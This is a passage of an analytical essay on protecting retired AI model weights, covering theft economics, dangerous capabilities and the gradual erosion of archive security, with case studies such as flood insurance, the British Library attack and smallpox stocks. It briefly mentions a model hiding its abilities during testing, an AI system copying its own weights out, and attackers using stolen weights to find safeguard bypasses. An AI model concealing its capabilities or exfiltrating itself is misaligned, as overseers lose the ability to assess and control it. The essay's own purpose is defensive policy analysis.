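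Even a lag of ten months is shorter than the typical model's time on sale, so the commercial case for less protection looks strong. But it depends on companies continuing to release good open-weight models. If they stopped, or governments made them stop, old closed weights could keep their value for much longer.

The probability of theft may fall along with the loss it would cause. In Ebel and Mitra's model, an attacker doesn't try if the chance of success per attempt is below 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is the gain from success. If an attempt costs $1 million and the weights are worth $100 million to the thief, the defences have to keep that chance below about 1% to deter an attempt. If the weights' value falls fourfold each year, they are worth about $1.6 million after three years, and any chance below 47% is enough. The fall in value deters only thieves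 who want to save money on training.

### Stakes that may not fall with age

A model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to in ten years. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Even if newer models are better, an old one remains just as useful to a terrorist.

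Stealing an old model adds little harm if free models already give the same help. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, so a thief looking for that kind of help may not need stolen weights. The developer has to make this comparison for each dangerous ability, because a free model can match an old one on general benchmarks and still be much worse at biology.

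Old weights can also become more capable than they were at retirement. For example, Ord says a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computing for each answer. He adds that many current techniques stop helping well before that point, but developers are quickly finding better ones. The argument that new weights are less valuable is therefore also a reason not to assume that an old model's abilities are fixed.

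A stolen model may also contain clues about its successors. Its structure could show a competitor the developer's design choices, and the checkpoints and logs would show much more. Attackers could use the weights to find inputs that get around the old model's safeguards, then try them on the newer model. There are no published estimates of how long these clues stay useful, but they probably do for as long as the developer uses the same methods, especially if it built a newer model directly from the old one's weights.

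The last stake is harm to the model itself, if it has welfare. *Model weight preservation* doubts that keeping the weights would be enough for such a being to survive. Its author compares weights to DNA. If somebody later used your stored DNA to create a happy person, you would not have survived. Weights encode a model's psychology, whereas DNA doesn't encode a person's. The author thinks the comparison still works, because someone in a distant galaxy with both your DNA and your psychology wouldn't be you either.

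If that is right, losing the weights may do the model little harm. Theft is different because a thief could run thousands of new copies and treat them however they liked. If those copies could suffer, the model's age would not make their suffering matter less, and cheaper computing would let the thief run more of them. Nobody can put a reliable dollar value on that suffering, so it can't go into the Gordon–Loeb formula like an ordinary loss.

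### Whether to keep a dangerous model at all

For some models, even very good protection may not be enough. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that the case for Anthropic's promise is considerable, but objects that it could oblige the company to keep something too dangerous. He thinks tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do, and notes that people have often discovered new abilities months after release. He imagines discovering that a model already in use is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. Keeping its weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He considers this scenario plausible enough that he thinks Anthropic should not have made the promise.

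A model stored on an encrypted tape in a vault can't copy itself out, so offline storage removes much of the second risk. The tape could still be stolen, and even a tiny chance of theft matters if the model is dangerous enough. If a theft would do $100 billion of harm, a 0.1% chance each year gives an expected loss of $100 million a year. Cutting that to $10 million would mean keeping the chance below one in 10,000 a year, and the developer has no practical way to show that it has done so. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because people reasonably want to pay more than the average loss to avoid them, so these figures probably understate the case for deletion.

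*Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". One reply is that an unbreakable promise might help developers make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, but the essay argues that a promise with exceptions for safety would be more believable. A commenter on Häggström's post suggested keeping a dangerous model offline for researchers to study, possibly with a date for permanent deletion. Researchers could then learn how the danger arose, but the weights would be in storage during the years when they were most valuable to a thief.

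Deleting an old model does the most good while no other available model has the same dangerous ability. Once a free model has it, deleting the old one achieves little, and researchers lose the chance to study it. A safety exception should therefore apply as soon as the developer discovers the danger, and it should require a decision about that particular model.

### Losses that fall on other people

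A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others. Suppose a theft in the earlier example would also cost other people $1 billion, and this amount doesn't fall as the model ages. Counting everyone's losses, the best extra spending is about $7.7 million in the first year and $6.1 million after three years. The developer's own losses would justify only $4 million in the first year and nothing after three. Cutting the extra spending to zero at that point would save the developer $6.1 million a year but raise the total expected loss by about $43 million, nearly all of it for other people.

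The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* finds a similar problem even between firms and their paying clients. Clients can't see how much a firm spends on security, and in the bank's model firms spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms rather than clients bear the cost of attacks.

The second remedy would work less well for old weights because people harmed by a stolen model may never learn where it came from, and a developer that has closed can't compensate anyone. A minimum level of protection is more promising, but it would waste money if it stayed the same after all the stakes had fallen.

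### A test for a justified cut

A developer should reduce protection only after reassessing each stake and recording the result. The table gives examples of evidence that would and wouldn't support a reduction.

| Stake | Good evidence for a cut | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Free or cheap models can do the work that customers paid for | The developer has stopped selling the model |
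| Dangerous capabilities | Free models give the same dangerous help, or better defences now prevent the harm | Newer models score higher on general benchmarks |
| Clues about newer models | The developer no longer uses the methods, or has published them | The old model is several years old |
| Harm to the model | Stronger reasons to think that it has no interests a theft could damage | Nobody knows whether it has any |

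The record should give the previous estimate for each stake, the new one and the reason for the change. It should include losses to other people, and someone who doesn't benefit from the savings should approve it. Without this record, nobody could later tell a justified cut from budget erosion.

The stake that needs the most protection should set the level of security for the whole model. If a model has lost its commercial value but its successor still uses the same secret methods, the developer should wait until those methods no longer matter before reducing security. Where the evidence is unclear, it should keep the existing protection, because it can hire more guards after a mistaken cut but can't get stolen weights back.

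## Whether protection shrinks without anyone deciding it should

An archive of retired models can lose much of its protection even if nobody decides that the models need less. If the example developer fixes its budget for archive staff at $2 million a year and wages rise by 3% a year, the money buys about 26% less staff time after ten years. This is budget erosion, a fall in real protection that happens without anyone deciding that the risk has fallen. No developer is known to have published what it spends on such an archive from year to year, so outsiders can't tell whether budget erosion is already happening. The nearest evidence comes from flood insurance, company security budgets, a hacked library, ageing government computers and stocks of the smallpox virus.

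Spending figures alone can't show whether protection has eroded. If better alarms let the developer manage with seven archive staff instead of eight, and testers find the archive just as hard to break into, the saving is an efficiency gain. If the developer cuts a post after a recorded reassessment of the stakes, the cut is justified. Postponing the purchase of a new tape drive by a year does no harm as long as the old drive keeps working and the money eventually comes. But if someone resigns and the developer leaves the post empty to save money, without asking whether the archive still needs eight people, protection has eroded. The developer made a budget decision without considering the risk.

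### How protection can shrink

The effect of rising wages is the easiest to calculate. The next table shows how many archive staff the developer can pay if each costs $250,000 at the start and wages rise by 3% a year.

| Years from the start | Budget stays at $2 million | Budget rises 2% a year with prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

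With three people at each site instead of four, one illness and one holiday would leave only one person to open the archive, which requires two. From the 24th year, the fixed budget could not pay for two people at both sites even if nobody was ever away. A budget linked to inflation would still lose about as much in thirty years as the fixed budget loses in ten.

Managers may not notice weaker protection, because even mediocre security can go years without a theft. Suppose thinner staffing raises the chance of a theft from 1% to 5% a year. The archive would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 90% at full staffing. A decade without a known theft is therefore weak evidence that the protection is good enough, and weaker still for weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and the owner may never find out. According to *Broad Bracketing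 for Low Probability Events*, companies and individuals often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes, where they have to choose between a certain cost now and a chance of a much larger one.

The people who made the promise also leave. If a tenth of those who know why the archive exists left each year, about a third of the original group would remain after ten years and only 4% after thirty. Their successors would take over an expense with no visible benefit, and might not know which precautions matter most.

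In a company that is still operating, the archive also competes with live systems for the same specialists. If attackers break into a system customers use, it makes sense to borrow someone from the archive for a month. But emergencies keep coming, and the archive has no customers to complain if that person never returns.

### Flood insurance after a flood

The best statistical evidence that people let protection lapse comes from American homeowners. Ordinary home insurance in the US doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide every year whether to buy a separate policy. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how these purchases change after a flood. The main data cover 1990 to 2007 and include 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. Gallagher compared policies per person in each flooded community with the level in the year before the flood,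 allowing for fixed differences between communities and for year-to-year changes in each state.

Purchases rose 8% above their pre-flood level in the year of the flood and were 9% above it a year later. They then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Gallagher's 2014 journal version describes the same spike and decline. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia over more than three decades, also found that floods increase purchases only temporarily.

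Neither price nor risk seems to explain the decline. The government sets the premiums and charges almost the same before and after a flood. Gallagher assumes that each community's chance of flooding stayed constant, which fits the official flood maps, and notes that most large flood defences were already in place by 1980. Homeowners responded about equally to low-cost and high-cost floods. In a simulation, people who took account of fifty years of flood records did not behave this way, because one more flood barely changed their estimate of the risk. The pattern makes more sense if people forget old floods, or if newcomers know only about floods since they arrived.

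The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but the decline did not differ significantly between counties where many people moved in and counties where few did. For an archive, it may not matter much whether staff forget the last incident or new staff never knew about it.

In Gallagher's study, purchases returned to their earlier level but did not fall below it. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra protection people buy after a scare fades, but not that ordinary protection keeps shrinking. The comparison is also limited because homeowners spend their own money and have no security department to remind them of the risk. If organisations nevertheless behave similarly, an archive that gets more money after a theft elsewhere might lose the increase within a decade.

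### Company security budgets in 2025 and 2026

Companies' security budgets are still growing on average, but more slowly. IANS (2025), a security research firm, and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 587 heads of information security between April and August 2025. Turner (2025) reports in *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Hits Five-Year Low, Hiring Slows* that average budget growth fell from 8% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. The share of respondents with a flat budget rose from 26% to 39%, and the share with an increase fell from 62% to 47%.

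Average budget growth of 4% would still keep up with a 3% rise in wages, but companies with flat budgets would lose purchasing power. Staff pay takes up 39% of the average security budget, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*. If pay rises by 3% and other prices don't change, a flat budget of that kind loses about 1.2% of its purchasing power in a year. A flat archive budget like the example developer's $2 million would lose almost 3%, because all of it goes on staff.

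The same survey's staffing figures are more worrying. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of security heads were able to expand their teams in 2022, but only 51% in 2024. In 2025 most teams stayed the same size or shrank, according to IANS's *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Report* (2025). Of the respondents, 89% said they were short of staff, and they reported that shortages had delayed or stopped security projects. These answers may overstate the shortage, because heads of security have an interest in saying that they need more people. Their pay rose by 6.7% in 2025, according to ASIS's *More Money for More Problems*, but that figure doesn't cover the staff who would guard an archive.

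More recent surveys give little support to the idea that security budgets normally shrink. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on 355 companies with revenue above $1 billion, found that budgets grew in 2025, though more slowly than the year before. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending in retail and hospitality rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, and that more than half of respondents expected a further increase. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* puts the number of respondents to that survey at over 200. Part of the rise could reflect different companies answering each year.

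All of these budgets are mainly for systems in daily use, so a company could increase its total spending every year and still let the protection of a dormant archive decline. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether archives benefited when AI laboratories moved staff into security in 2026 after incidents in their live systems. Archives may have gained from better monitoring, stricter vetting and more guards on shared premises, or they may equally have lost staff to the live systems. The laboratories don't seem to have said which. An outsider would need to know how many people work on the archive and whether that number rose or fell after the incidents.

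### The British Library and ageing government systems

The British Library's security had fallen behind by October 2023, when a criminal group called Rhysida attacked it. The group copied about 600 GB of files, encrypted or destroyed many of the Library's servers, and published the files when the Library didn't pay a ransom. The Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

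In 2019 the British Library met the requirements of Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK security certification. When the standard changed in 2022, the Library no longer complied because some of its core systems were too old, even though it had not removed any protection. Its board approved a major replacement programme that year, but the work was still under way when the attackers broke in.

Another weakness came from a deliberate choice. In 2020 the Library introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, for email and other cloud services. It left out its own servers because of cost, practicality and the effect on other projects. Staff recorded the risk, but the Library now thinks they may have underestimated the consequences. ICO's *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), from Britain's data-protection regulator, says that the attack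 escalated because an administrator account lacked this protection. The Library thinks the gap probably helped the attackers get in, but can't be certain how they did so.

People at the Library knew about the old systems and the missing protection and had plans to deal with both, so this was not purely drift. It seems more that the Library had postponed several expenses and faced the consequences all at once. Its managers escalated individual risks that were clearly too large, but were worse at adding up the many small ones they had accepted. An archive could make the same mistake by leaving one post empty, delaying one audit and keeping one old drive, each for a sensible reason.

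Competition for money and staff also weakened the Library's security. From 2013 the law required the Library to collect digital publications. It paid for some of the necessary systems from its core funds, so it kept older systems longer than it had intended. Its technology department was overstretched and relied increasingly on outside contractors, whose access became harder to manage. The Library planned to review that access in 2024, but the attack came first. A blog post from LSE (2024) attributes the weaknesses to a lack of investment in the Library's own technical staff.

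The Library's collections fared much better than the systems around them. It had secure copies of its digital material and catalogue data, and it believes strong encryption protected its sensitive, unedited copy of the electoral roll. Protection can therefore hold for particular items while the rest of an institution's security fails. An offline vault of model weights would also have far fewer ageing systems than a national library. But backup copies would not undo the theft of secret weights.

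American government systems provide more cases, though in less detail. For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO asked 24 federal agencies to name the three old computer systems they most needed to replace. It scored the 69 systems they named on attributes such as age, vendor support and security risk. The 11 worst were between 23 and 60 years old. Seven of these had known security weaknesses, and four used hardware or software that the vendor no longer supported.

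Those figures come from systems the auditors selected for being bad, so they don't describe a typical system. The GAO's 2024 review of air traffic control is a little more representative because it covered 138 older systems, not just the worst few. The aviation authority had classed 105 of them as unsustainable or potentially unsustainable.

The security of old systems can weaken unnoticed because the systems still work. Marisol Cruz Cain, a GAO director quoted in Nextgov's *Decade-old cyber advice from GAO remains unimplemented, watchdog says* (2024), said that many old systems are reliable in daily use but no longer get regular security updates. Similarly, a tape vault's doors can work for twenty years while its encryption becomes obsolete and the last people who understand the drives retire.

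Systems can go without upgrades for years after they are known to need them. In 2019 the GAO named the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernising, and by February 2025 agencies had finished only three. One still had no planned completion date. "We've been kicking this can down the road," Kevin Walsh said in the GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025). The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on computing and security, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. An archive's owner could likewise pay for guards every year but never fund new drives or encryption.

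### Forgotten and guarded smallpox

On 1 July 2014, a scientist clearing a cold room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found twelve cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They contained 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox. The labels suggested that the vials dated from between 1946 and 1964. The US Food and Drug Administration used the room, and according to its review (FDA, 2016), nobody knows who made the vials or how they got there.

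By then only two centres, one American and one Russian, were supposed to hold the virus, as the World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended after the eradication of smallpox in 1980. The FDA did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories at that point, or in 2003, when a federal programme for controlling dangerous germs began. The original owner had left without destroying the vials or handing them over. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no one person was responsible for everything in it.

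The vials had no budget, so a budget cut did not cause this. They are an extreme example of what can happen after a sponsor leaves. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a copy of old weights on a departed engineer's disk or in a forgotten cloud account. That copy would be unprotected, however well the company guarded the official archive.

Other forgotten stocks may exist. *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014) reports a warning from the virologist Peter Jahrling that even a thorough search could miss samples that disorganised scientists had put in unexpected places decades earlier. Stray copies of weights could be even harder to find, because anyone with access can make another copy without removing the first.

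The two authorised stocks, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk, have fared much better. Since 2007 the WHO has had a mandate to inspect both every two years. The WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, named after the virus that causes smallpox, lists fifteen visits between March 2009 and May 2026. Independent experts carry them out, and the WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

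In the latest inspection, WHO (2026) found that the American stock still met international standards and that nothing needed immediate correction, though it identified some areas for improvement and asked for a plan. In April 2021, one of the long-term freezers broke down, and the CDC moved its samples to another until August, according to a WHO committee report reproduced in *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*. The CDC informed the WHO in writing. If the freezer had been forgotten, the failure could have gone unnoticed until someone opened it.

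Some of the inspections have been late. The WHO did not visit VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, or the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of the delay, which suggests that an inspection system can miss visits when its staff are busy with an emergency.

Inspection deserves only part of the credit for the success of the two stocks. Both governments have strong reasons to guard a virus that could cause a pandemic, and scientists still use the stocks for research, so they are not fully dormant. Inspection reports describe the condition of the laboratories, not how much their owners spend. Still, these stocks are the best available example of protection that has lasted decades after the original threat disappeared.

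These cases can't show how often protection erodes. Break-ins lead to inquiries, but people rarely have a reason to report on an archive that has gone thirty years without a break-in. Many archives may have stayed secure, or become less secure without anyone noticing. The cases are more useful for identifying what can go wrong and what a developer could do about it.

### Which safeguards would help

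A ring-fenced fund, which the developer can spend only on the archive, would keep the archive's money from going to live systems. Such a fund would have helped the British Library when new duties drew on its core funds. An endowment can provide this protected income even after the original sponsor leaves. The flood study supports setting up the fund soon after an incident, while people still feel the risk. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewing contracts to preserve the increase in insurance that follows a flood, though he warns that some homeowners may overreact and buy too much. Money alone would not have helped with the smallpox vials, because nobody was responsible for spending it.

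The fund's yearly payment of $2 million should rise with wages. At 3% a year it would reach about $2.7 million after ten years, and the developer would spend $2.9 million more over the decade than with a fixed budget. A general wage index may not keep up with pay for security specialists. If their pay rose by 5% a year and the index by 3%, the archive would lose more than a sixth of its purchasing power in ten years. The developer would avoid this problem by promising eight qualified staff instead, as long as it could reduce the number when tests showed that new equipment did the job equally well.

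Outside inspection can detect a decline that the budget doesn't reveal. An inspector could count the staff, check that two people attend each opening, restore a model from tape and ask who would take over each part of the encryption key. The smallpox inspections are a reasonable pattern to follow, with a fixed schedule, independent experts and public reports that leave out sensitive details. WHO gave the CDC 30 days to produce an action plan (WHO, 2017). Outside audits and testing made up about 2% to 3% of the guarding budgets estimated earlier.

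The GAO's experience suggests that inspection works poorly if nobody has to act on the findings. The WHO can't force the American or Russian government to act either, but the repositories have more to lose from a bad report. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states meet, reviews whether they should keep the virus at all. The Assembly endorsed keeping the virus in 2024, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A developer that has made a voluntary promise faces no comparable review, but its agreement with the inspector could require it to publish any failure and pay for repairs by a set date. Cutting the archive's funding as punishment would be a mistake because it would leave the weights even less protected.

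Minimum standards would stop a series of small cuts from reducing protection below a set level. They should specify measures, such as having two people at every opening and testing the backups annually, because a minimum in dollars would lose value over time. An outside body should update the standards as attacks improve. If Cyber Essentials Plus had stayed as it was in 2019, the British Library might have kept its certificate without becoming any safer. The fund should hold a reserve to pay for these updates. Lowering the minimum for a particular model should require the same recorded reassessment as any other justified cut.

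Some of the cheapest safeguards come from the FDA's response to the vials. Every storage unit now needs a named person responsible for all its contents, and departing scientists have to transfer or destroy dangerous material. The FDA also requires an up-to-date electronic inventory and planned to carry out unannounced audits. A developer could apply the same rules to people with access to weights and search its cloud accounts and old disks for unrecorded copies, which an inspection of the official vault alone would miss.

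If a developer could afford only two of these safeguards, a wage-linked fund and outside inspection would probably be the best pair. Inspection can reveal that the fund has become too small or that nobody is spending it properly, and the fund can pay for repairs that might otherwise wait for years. The inspector should report to the fund's trustees as well as to the developer, because the developer may be short of money or no longer exist when action is most needed.
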